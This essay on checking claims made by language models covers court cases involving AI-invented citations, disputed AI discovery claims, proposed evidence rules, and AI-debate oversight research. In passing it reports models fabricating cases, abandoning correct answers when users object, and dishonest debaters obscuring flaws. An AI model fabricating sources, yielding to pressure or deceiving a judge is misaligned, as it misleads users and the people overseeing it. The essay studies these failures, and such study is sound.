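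Blinding means the person judging a result does not know which judgment would favor the hypothesis. In a drug trial, the doctor who rates patients' recovery does not know who received the drug. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) compared blinded and nonblinded assessors within the same trials. Nonblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36 percent on average. Blinding removes this bias but does not remove errors unrelated to the assessor's hopes, such as a misdiagnosis that affects both groups equally.

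A laboratory calibrates an instrument by using it to measure something whose value is already known, such as a certified 100-gram weight. The test shows how far off the instrument is under those conditions, but a scale that is correct at 100 grams may still be wrong at 5 kilograms.

The program statcheck screens papers for statistical errors, as the GRIM test does for impossible means. It recalculates the p-value, the number researchers use to judge significance, from other figures in the same sentence. If a paper reports a t-value of 1.80 with 28 degrees of freedom and claims that p is below 0.05, statcheck flags the result, because p is about 0.083. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, found at least one inconsistent p-value in about half of the papers they could check. In one paper in eight, an inconsistency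 might have changed the conclusion. Like GRIM, statcheck cannot detect invented numbers that are consistent with each other.

### Two papers written by agents

Kirgis and colleagues combined several of these practices to test whether AI agents can do original research. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public, so an agent could not find the answers online or have learned them in training. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tabular data no longer resembles a model's training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for computing. The papers' authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

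Reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they tested their best ideas on small or artificial data and gave them up too early. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Checking the references and rerunning the code would not have revealed the mistake, because the individual results could all be accurate.

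Before the runs, twelve collaborators wrote down their predictions. Their median estimate was a 30 percent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they could not fix. They were wrong, and because they had written down that prediction, they could not claim afterward to have expected the result.

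The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. Claude's reviews of its own drafts never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But both papers were bad, so nobody can tell from these reviews whether Claude would recommend accepting a good one. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts, which both agents mentioned in their final reports.

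Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when the researchers repeated one of the tests with it. The researchers have released the reviews so that other experts can judge them, and have also released the agents' logs from the one project that is now public.

Mathematicians set up a similar test, called First Proof, in February 2026. The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) describes how Martin Hairer and others each contributed a question from their own unpublished research. They published the answers in encrypted form and released the key later, so they could not change the answers after seeing what the models wrote. In Scientific American, one mathematician said colleagues were in shock at what the tools could do, while a student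 who had used AI on similar problems was somewhat disappointed by the models' performance.

### The disputed enzyme system

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. An agent noticed a series of short, repeating pieces of DNA next to one of these genes. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

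Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same system for four years. The team had not published its findings but had shared drafts and data with Claude while using it for other work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system and that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, gives both accounts.

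The announcement contained several claims, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

- **The pattern exists.** Anyone can look for it in the DNA sequences, and two groups say they have found it.
- **The system was unknown.** Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme itself, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*. It claims only the discovery of the repeats beside the enzyme and their likely role. Mestre says his team found the repeats more than a year ago, and the New York Times reviewed messages and figures that document his research.
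- **Claude found it independently.** Mestre suspects that his work guided the model but says he cannot be sure, and NDTV reports no established evidence that it did. To settle the question, somebody would need to examine the prompts, the agents' logs and the training data, which Anthropic holds.
- **It may edit genes.** Nobody knows yet what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the results are interesting but preliminary and do not demonstrate gene editing.

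If Claude did work independently, Mestre's research amounts to a replication, which makes the finding less new but more credible. If his drafts influenced Claude, the agreement between their results adds little credibility.

A claim of novelty can also fail because someone misunderstands a word. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, a website had listed the problems as "open". Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that already solved the problems, which was still useful.

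### A laboratory test of a model's designs

A protein binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target molecule, as some medicines do. Each new design is in effect a hypothesis that the protein will bind to its target. A laboratory can make the protein and measure whether it binds, and the result does not depend on how convincing the model's explanation is.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports such a test. Two models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, tried to design binders for 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Depending on the setup, 22 to 35 percent of the designs bound to their target, compared with the 10 to 15 percent that Anthropic gives as typical for such projects.

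The share of designs that work is more informative than the share of targets with at least one working design. If each design has a 12 percent chance of working, 20 designs per target would produce at least one working binder for 92 percent of targets. The typical rate comes from other projects, whose targets may have been easier or harder than Claude's. These are also the company's own figures. A stronger test would have human specialists design binders for the same 15 targets, without the laboratory staff knowing whose designs they were measuring.

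### What users and organizations can copy

Few users can run a laboratory experiment, but any user can decide in advance what would count against a claim. Before opening the Act, the tenant might write down that the penalty claim fails unless the Act penalizes landlords specifically for keeping a deposit. Otherwise, a tenant who hopes for $5,400 and finds a penalty for entering a flat without notice may accept it as support for the claim. Before testing a legal or medical chatbot, a company can likewise write down the questions, the correct answers and the error rate at which it will not buy.

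For a blind check, the tenant can also send a lawyer the facts and ask what the landlord owes, without mentioning the chatbot's figure. An organization can have one employee answer a sample of questions without the model, and have a second compare those answers with the model's without knowing which are which.

Organizations can test their own reviewers by planting errors, as Schroter and colleagues did. Suppose a firm inserts 20 false claims into the model's drafts and its reviewers catch 14. Their estimated false-pass rate is 30 percent, although with only 20 errors the true rate could plausibly be from about 12 to 54 percent. The planted errors should resemble the ones the model makes, and before the drafts go out, someone has to remove any that the reviewers missed.

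Reporting failures is hard because it usually makes the person reporting them look worse. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances. If each paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would produce at least one acceptance 88 percent of the time. The Japanese company Sakana AI was more open, disclosing that one of three papers by its AI Scientist had scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold.

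MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve along with the 722 manuscripts. Infobae quotes him as saying that this is how open science works. A week before the release, AGMAI had asked AI companies to say how they chose their problems and how many of comparable difficulty their models had failed to solve. OpenAI did publish statistics on the number of problems attempted, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. But readers cannot find the number of failures by subtracting the manuscripts from the attempts, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough.

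How the model failed also matters. In an invented example, a model attempts 4,000 problems and solves 720. If it offered proofs for only 800 and reported failure on the rest, 90 percent of its proofs were correct. If it offered confident proofs for all 4,000, only 18 percent were. A mathematician who receives a new proof from the model needs to know which rate applies, but a list of the 720 successes would be the same in both cases.

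The choice of problems matters just as much. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific that the model had probably posed them. If so, it may have picked problems that suited its methods, and its success rate would be a poor guide to how it handles problems other people bring to it. A firm has the same problem if it judges its chatbot by the memos its lawyers used. To learn how often the chatbot is right, the firm would also have to count the memos the lawyers threw away and the questions they stopped asking.

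## What legal practice offers as a model

Judges and jurors have to decide questions about medicine, engineering and accounting that they could not answer themselves, and most of what they hear comes from people who want to win. Court procedure has four safeguards. A named person must sign each document and answer for it. Lawyers must read every authority they cite. The opposing side looks for errors because it gains from any it finds. The judge excludes expert opinion that rests on an unreliable method. The use of language models has now tested all four safeguards, and American courts have documented the results in detail.

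### Signing and reading

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer, or a party without one, must sign every brief. Whoever presents the brief certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law" or by a serious argument for changing the law, and that its factual claims are supported by evidence or probably will be. A court can punish a false certification.

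A signature gives the signer a reason to check a claim, because the signer is held responsible if it is false. The signature itself doesn't verify the claim. Nobody has signed the chatbot's answer about the deposit, but if the tenant copies it into a court filing and signs, the tenant becomes responsible for the citation to *Harlow v. Dene Properties*.

In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court in New York said that a reasonable inquiry requires lawyers, at a minimum, to read the authorities they rely on. Reading a case shows whether it exists and supports the claim, but does not reveal other cases the lawyer never found. Most states' ethics rules also require lawyers to tell the court about controlling authority directly against their client's position if the other side has not mentioned it, but this duty covers only authority they know of.

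### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

The toy company Flycatcher sued a group of sellers in New York for trademark infringement, among other things. Judge Failla's decision in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* describes how Steven Feldman, one of the defense lawyers, asked the court in June 2025 to dismiss the claims against his client, Affable. His brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist, and attributed invented quotations to real cases.

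Two days after Feldman filed the brief, Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, emailed him a list of the faulty citations. Feldman replied that he could no longer afford the database he needed to verify some of them, and he asked MacMull to check his corrected draft. MacMull refused. Feldman then falsely claimed to have told the court about the problem, and MacMull reported it himself.

Failla ordered Feldman to explain why she should not punish him. His response compared lawyers to the scribes of ancient Assyria and included a quotation that he attributed to *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known 2023 case about invented citations, but that came from an article about the case. In August, before Failla had decided whether to punish him, Feldman submitted another brief, which cited a nonexistent case called *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. The case he meant had a similar name, and he had cited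 it correctly earlier in the same lawsuit.

Feldman testified at a hearing that he had found cases for the first brief through Google and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, used a citation checker called Paxton AI, and finally "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He admitted that he had never checked all the citations himself. He suggested that the reviews had introduced the errors, but Failla found this explanation incoherent and concluded that AI had invented the cases and Feldman had never verified them.

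If she is right, all 14 invented cases probably passed all three reviews. Three independent checks that each caught 70 percent of invented cases would have let through fewer than one of the 14 on average. Feldman was an unreliable witness, and his reviews may have been less thorough than he said. Perhaps none of them included checking the citations against a database of real cases. He could have done that at a bar association library with Westlaw and Lexis, but he told Failla he had no time to go.

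Feldman also described looking for other cases that cited the one he wanted to use. Failla accepted that this is part of good research, but it shows only what another court thought the case said, so Feldman still had to read the case itself.

On February 5, 2026, Failla struck Affable's filings and entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a decision on its arguments. Because she had raised sanctions herself, she could impose them only if she found bad faith. According to National Law Review (2026), she found that Feldman either knew the cases he cited were not good law or avoided finding out, although he was aware that his way of using AI would very probably produce false citations. She gave the most weight to the fact that he carried on after several warnings.

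The harshest penalty fell on the client, Affable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy is to sue its lawyer, Feldman, for malpractice. That may be little comfort to a company that hired a lawyer because it could not judge legal arguments itself.

In October, according to National Law Review, Failla also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported him. The lawyer had asked for $43,086.59, but Failla cut the fees by a tenth, largely because Feldman works alone and has limited means. The $4,209 cut implies original fees of about $42,090, or 73 hours at the approved rate of $575 an hour, including time spent applying for the money. Looking up 60 cases at five minutes each would have taken Feldman five hours.

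### When the opponent misses the error too

MacMull, who caught Feldman's errors, represented a co-defendant who also wanted the case dismissed, so the adversarial system does not deserve the credit. He told Feldman that his ethical obligations would require him to report the errors.

In *Dec v. Mullin*, the opposing side did not notice that a lawyer had cited invented cases. National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) reports that the lawyer cited two nonexistent cases and a false quotation in an appeal. At oral argument he denied using AI, and he later admitted copying the passage from another brief, which nobody could locate. On March 30, 2026, the federal appeals court in Chicago admonished him but imposed no other penalty, because the errors were unintentional and he was sorry. The court added that the other side's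 failure to notice "also gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree".

The invented cases appeared in the section on the standard of review, which is how closely an appeals court examines the lower court's decision. Both sides agreed on the standard, so the opponent had little reason to look up the citations in that section. Adversarial checking has this weakness in general, because opponents test the claims they dispute. If the tenant and the landlord both believe in the 30-day limit because both asked a chatbot, neither will check it.

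Payments like the one in *Flycatcher* give lawyers more reason to check each other's citations. National Law Review describes this as effectively deputizing one's adversary. But a lawyer who checks 60 citations and finds no problems wins no award, and the client pays for the time.

Most chatbot advice, such as what a model tells a patient about a dose, has no opposing party who would benefit from finding a mistake in it.

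### What a count of court cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations in filings. On August 11, 2026, it listed 1,870 cases. The problem extends beyond a few careless lawyers, and many of the filers had no lawyer.

The count does not show how common invented citations are, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many fakes went unnoticed. It also cannot show whether the problem is getting worse. Suppose lawyers file 100 briefs with invented cases every year, and courts write about 10 of them. If opponents start checking and courts write about 40 the next year, the count quadruples while the number of bad briefs stays the same. Better models could also reduce the share of filings that are bad while wider use of AI increases the number of bad filings. A firm that wants to know its own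 risk would learn more by checking a random sample of its own briefs.

### Judges as gatekeepers for expert opinion

Ordinary witnesses mostly testify about what they saw or heard. Experts may also give opinions, and Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the conditions. The side that offers an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

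The rule follows *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families claimed that a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of earlier patient data. The Supreme Court told judges to examine whether an expert's method is sound and suggested several factors to consider. It later extended the judge's role to experts outside science, such as engineers.

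To see how the factors might apply to AI, suppose the landlord uploads photographs of the flat's carpet to an AI tool, which reports that the tenant's dog caused $1,500 of damage. The landlord offers the printout as evidence. (A state court would hear a dispute like this under its own rules, but many states have similar ones.)

| Daubert factor | Question about the method | The landlord's carpet tool |
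|---|---|---|
| Testing | Has anyone tested it? | Somebody would need carpets whose history is already known |
| Peer review | Have other specialists examined it in print? | The vendor may keep its training data secret |
| Error rate and standards | How often is it wrong, and what rules govern its use? | A rate measured on new carpets may not hold for old ones |
| General acceptance | Do specialists rely on it? | Surveyors might use it to estimate costs but not to decide who is to blame |

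These are good questions for any user to ask about a model, because they concern the method rather than the confidence of the person or program using it. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court added that judges need not accept an opinion linked to the data only by the expert's own say-so. Much of what chatbots write also has no link to the data beyond the assertion itself.

Admitting an opinion does not settle whether it is true. In many trials, experts for both sides pass Rule 702 and then contradict each other, so at least one of them is wrong. Judges are usually not specialists, and two judges may reach different conclusions about the same method.

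### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly covers an expert who uses AI to form an opinion, but it is less clear what happens if the landlord offers the carpet printout without an expert. Furman (2026), chair of the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, explains the concern in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. An AI system's unreliability may be hidden in the program. The usual objection to secondhand statements probably does not apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. The witness who presents the result may have merely "pressed the button".

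In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended publishing a draft of a new Rule 707 for public comment (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2025). The draft, quoted in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, would apply when a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert and the same evidence from a witness would be subject to Rule 702. The court could then admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

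The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. According to the draft minutes attached to Furman's report, 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Many commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* cites an association of trial lawyers that worried about the effect on routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. It also reports a concern that poorer parties could not afford the technical experts they would need.

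WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), a nonprofit law firm's summary of its own comment, says the draft rule would let in more unreliable testimony. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows" AI evidence without an expert, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth is right that Rule 702 leaves this gap, but a rule that lists the conditions for using AI evidence without an expert could still encourage lawyers to try it.

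The committee also heard conflicting accounts of whether the problem exists yet. According to testimony in U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), it is improbable that anyone would risk offering such evidence without an expert. The Justice Department also told the committee that the problem had not yet appeared in court. But Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said that defenders were already seeing it. She distinguished a program that copies the contents of a phone from an AI tool that does an expert's work by reading the copy and inferring who is connected to whom. Nobody seems to have counted how often such evidence comes up, so it is hard to say who is right.

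The revised draft meets several of the objections. It covers only "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side, and exempts facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though other proof could be enough in exceptional circumstances.

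The committee's draft note lists examples of such proof, including convincing validation tests and objective studies with a low error rate. It would also have courts consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it. A narrow tool that does the same task thousands of times can meet these conditions much more easily than a general chatbot, which has no single error rate.

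On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule and agreed unanimously to discuss the revised draft with technical experts and lawyers in the fall. The Standing Committee, the body above it, met on June 3 and 4, but Furman's report had put Rule 707 before that meeting only for information. The decision not to proceed therefore came in May, although National Law Review attributes it to the Standing Committee. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

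Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panelists at the fall meeting on October 15 had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software". Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Rule 707 is so far still a draft as a result, and a federal judge who receives the carpet printout today must apply the existing rules.

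### Certificates in Ontario and disclosure in England

Some judges want lawyers to certify that they have checked any AI-generated material. Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal Judge Proposes Rule 11 Amendment to Address Generative AI* describes Judge Barksdale's proposal to add this requirement to Rule 11, modeled on judicial rules in Florida. Baker Botts reports that the papers for an October 2026 meeting of the civil rules committee advised against an AI-specific certificate on the grounds that courts already have the tools they need. *Flycatcher* supports that view because Failla punished Feldman without a new rule.

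Since December 2024, Ontario has required lawyers who file a factum, the Canadian equivalent of a brief, to certify that every authority listed in it is authentic. The rule applies whether or not they used AI, so nobody has to define AI. It also makes it harder for them to claim afterwards that checking was somebody else's job. But it has not stopped invented citations. In *Ko v. Li* (2025), when the rule was already in force, a Toronto judge found that a factum cited cases that did not seem to exist. A lawyer could also honestly certify that a case is authentic when the court decided the opposite of what the factum claims.

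English courts put more weight on the duties of experts, whose duty to the court overrides any duty to the party who pays them. In November 2026, a judge told expert witnesses to be transparent about their use of AI, in line with a recommendation by the Civil Justice Council (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). Disclosure shows the other side which questions to ask, although it does not test the expert's opinion. For example, an expert who says that a model summarized the medical records can expect someone to compare the summary with the records.

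### Two models before a judge

An opponent can also be a model. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two models argue opposite sides before a person who knows less than either. They hoped that lying in such a debate would be harder than exposing a lie.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models with access to a story argued for different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge could not read the story. Human judges picked the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. For language model judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent.

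The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that appeared in it, so the judges had an external check as well as the arguments. A debater could still quote selectively, but the opponent could then quote the next sentence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate helped model judges when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone.

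A later paper, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), tested people who already held strong opinions. They judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change after talking either to two models arguing opposite sides or to a single model. People who heard the debate were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than those who talked to a single model. Debate helped people with mainstream beliefs more than it helped skeptics. The improvement is useful but modest, and human judges were still wrong about 30 percent of the time.

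The debaters' confidence is little help to a judge. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) asked models during debates how likely they were to win. Their average estimate was 73 percent at the start and 83 percent by the last round, though the two sides' chances should average 50 percent.

A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long and complicated that an honest debater cannot find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that different debating rules let an honest model win without doing much more work than its opponent. The proof depends on assumptions about how stable the arguments are, and it does not show that today's models would debate this way.

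In experiments like the one with stories, the researchers know the right answer and assign one model to defend it. The tenant has no guarantee that either model will defend the right answer. If both models learned the same wrong penalty, they may argue about whether it applies and never question the amount, much as neither side in *Dec v. Mullin* questioned the invented cases. The debate experiments also used models that are now old. Stronger debaters may be better at finding each other's errors or better at defending false claims, and accuracy figures from 2024 and 2025 cannot show which effect is larger.

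### What does not carry over to models

Courts can penalize people who make false claims. Feldman lost money and Affable lost its case, but the AI tools faced no penalty. A developer can train a model to make fewer errors, and customers can sue the developer or switch to a competitor, but none of this gives the model an incentive to look up a case before answering the next question, as the threat of a fine does for a lawyer. An organization that uses a model therefore still needs a person to sign for the work. That person needs enough time and access to sources to check it, because a signature without checking only establishes who is to blame.

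Cross-examination also works differently on a chatbot. A lawyer can ask a human witness how far away the car was, whether it was dark, and who is paying for the testimony, and the answers help the jury judge the witness's memory and motives. If the tenant asks a chatbot where it learned about the 30-day limit, it has no memory of learning it, so it generates a plausible answer to that question too. It does the same if the tenant asks whether it has any reason to mislead them.

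The committee's note on Rule 707 suggests that an opponent could attack an AI system's output by showing that the system had given inconsistent results before. This would expose some guesses, as repeating a question does, but not errors the system makes consistently. Pressing a model can also backfire, because models sometimes abandon a correct answer when the user objects.

Questions are more useful when they produce new claims that the tenant can check. The tenant can ask which section sets the penalty, for example, and then read that section. The tenant can also start a new conversation, describe the dispute from the landlord's side, and ask for the best reasons to keep the deposit. A good answer might mention the exemption for resident landlords in section 45, which the tenant would then have to check in the Act.

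## Deciding how far to check when tests are costly or missing

Reading section 45 takes the tenant ten minutes and costs nothing. Other checks are expensive, and some claims can't yet be settled by any check. Anyone who relies on a language model therefore has to decide which claims to check, how thoroughly, and what to do about the rest.

### When a check is worth its price

Suppose a chatbot tells a small company that it can leave its office lease after five years without a penalty. If the claim is false, the company will lose $50,000. A lawyer would read the lease for $150. On average, a check is worth its price if

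p · d · L > c

- p is the probability that the claim is false.
- d is the share of false claims that the check detects, or 1 minus its false-pass rate.
- L is the loss if a false claim stands.
- c is the cost of the check, including time spent on false alarms.

Suppose p is 2 percent and d is 90 percent in this invented case. The check is then worth 0.02 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $900, six times the lawyer's fee. It would still be worth the fee if only slightly more than one such claim in 300 were false.

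If the lawyer finds nothing wrong, the probability that the claim is false drops to about 0.2 percent, so a second opinion from an equally good lawyer would be worth much less, about $92. It would be worth even less if both lawyers tend to miss the same things.

The rule assumes that the company can still avoid the loss when it learns of the error, so the lawyer should read the lease before the company signs it. Because the rule also relies on averages, a firm or patient should check more than it indicates when a single error could bankrupt the firm or kill the patient. Neither could recover from such a loss later.

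The hardest number to know is p. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested what happens when a checker misjudges it. A Claude model reviewed short financial briefs and could look up each of their nine figures in company filings. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and an error that reached the client as 10 hours. In the main comparison, 30 percent of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew this, no errors got through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3 percent, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the values in its instructions, it saved about 21 minutes per brief but caused 135 minutes of damage per brief. The experiment covered only one AI reviewer, but the same calculation would apply to a person who underestimated p as badly.

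Lijo also shows mathematically that a better model may not reduce the number of errors that get through. As the model makes fewer errors, a sensible checker spends less time on each draft, and in the simplest version of the calculation these two effects cancel out. The work gets faster but no more accurate until the model is so good that its drafts are no longer worth checking. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it loses 10 hours, so checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. The exact result depends on assumptions about how people find errors, and is only approximate under other assumptions.

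### Auditing a sample

An organization can estimate p by checking a random sample of claims. If a sample of n claims contains no errors, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, a rule Lijo takes from Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). So after 60 claims with no errors, the error rate could still be about 5 percent. At that rate, a random 60 claims would all be true about 4.6 percent of the time. One error among the 60 raises the limit to nearly 8 percent. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes about 300 claims with no errors.

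Claude Haiku 5.5, which drafted Lijo's briefs, made no errors of its own in 140 of them, which puts its error rate below about 2.1 percent. At the prices in the instructions, checking every figure is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 4.5 percent, so the review was unnecessary. But nobody could have known that without first checking many briefs. The 2.1 percent limit is somewhat too low, because the 140 briefs covered only 20 sets of filings.

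A model with a low average error rate can still make rare, grave errors. Suppose a medical chatbot makes 3,000 claims a month, 30 of them about doses for children, and all 30 are wrong. If everything else is right, its overall error rate is 1 percent, and a random sample of 60 claims has a 54 percent chance of including none of the 30. Even if the sample includes a wrong dose, that error adds no more to the average than a wrong opening time for the clinic. The cost rule treats the two errors differently, because L is a few dollars for the opening time and possibly a child's life for the dose. The clinic should check every dose and sample the rest.

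### Claims with no decisive test

No amount of checking can settle some claims before the user has to act. If a chatbot gives a patient a 70 percent chance of living five years, either survival or death would be consistent with that estimate. If a statute tells landlords to return deposits "promptly" and no court has said what that means, a tenant can't learn from the statute whether six weeks is prompt. A borrower can check a forecast of next year's interest rates only after choosing a mortgage. A company that follows advice to enter a new market never sees what would have happened if it had stayed out.

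People can still check parts of these claims, such as the stage of the patient's disease, the wording of the statute, today's interest rate and the competitors' prices. Checking these first makes sense because a prognosis for the wrong stage is not worth taking to a specialist. For the rest, people use several substitutes for a decisive test.

### Panels of experts

Specialists often disagree, so asking several of them is an imperfect substitute for a test. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts independently graded the same 50 answers to law exam questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Their grades differed by 1.95 points on average.

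Experts disagree even about questions that have a right answer. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected three judgments, mostly from financial professionals, on each of 1,200 language model answers. The graders could see a correct reference answer, and the finance questions were written to be unambiguous. All three graders agreed on whether the answer was correct in only 54 percent of cases. In 14 percent, they reached no consensus or agreed that they were not sure. The strict grading may be part of the reason, since any mistake in a long answer made it incorrect.

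Agreement was much higher in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), where two of the paper's authors graded answers to questions about statutes. They had the official answers and the relevant legal documents, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper says that grading under these conditions did not require specialized legal expertise. That is encouraging for organizations with few experts, but unsettled questions have no official answer to give graders.

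A panel can still raise or lower confidence in a claim. If three experts are each right 80 percent of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. They should answer separately, and before they see the model's answer. If they split, the user learns of a disagreement that the model's confident answer may well have hidden. A tenant whose lawyers disagree about "promptly" might settle for less than the full amount.

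### Written criteria

Experts can also write down in advance what a good answer must contain. The best-known example in medicine is HealthBench, an OpenAI test from 2025. *Medmarks* (2026) describes it as 5,000 conversations with 48,562 criteria written by physicians, about ten per conversation. Several physicians validated the 34 criteria used in one subset, which cover critical matters such as when to send someone to emergency care.

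For its 2026 successor, *HealthBench Professional*, three or more physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each example in three phases. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.4 outperforms doctors on this test even when the doctors have unlimited time and web access. This is a developer's result on its own test. When OpenAI made a similar claim about the 2025 version, it conceded that doctors do not normally write chat-style answers, which limits the comparison, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A doctor who gives the right advice in two sentences may lose points for everything left out.

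Written criteria turn one vague judgment into several narrow ones, which makes disagreements easier to locate. But a score measures only how many criteria an answer meets, not what happens to the patient. An answer could meet every criterion and still contain an invented dose if none of them covers the dose.

### Records of resolved forecasts

Users can't check a new forecast in advance, but they can compare a model's past forecasts with what happened. If a model gave 100 events a 70 percent chance and about 70 of them happened, those probabilities were well calibrated. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The model in this example scores about 0.21. Always forecasting 50 percent would score 0.25, and perfect forecasts would score 0.

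A model can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. If recessions occur in one year out of ten, a model that predicts a 10 percent chance every year is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which years are riskier. Short records are also unreliable. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 20 independent events a 70 percent chance, anywhere from 10 to 18 of them could easily happen. The record should include only forecasts the model made before the outcome was known, since a model may reproduce an outcome that was in its training text.

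Interest rate forecasts can build up a useful track record within a few years. A hospital can build one for prognoses by following up past patients. This would show whether outcomes given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, but not whether 70 percent was the right figure for a particular patient. Strategic advice rarely produces a track record, because each decision differs from the last and nobody sees what would have happened under the alternative.

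### Models as graders

Expert checking is slow and expensive. The financial professionals in Krumdick and colleagues' study needed about an hour to write and verify each question and its answer. Many developers therefore have a language model grade answers instead.

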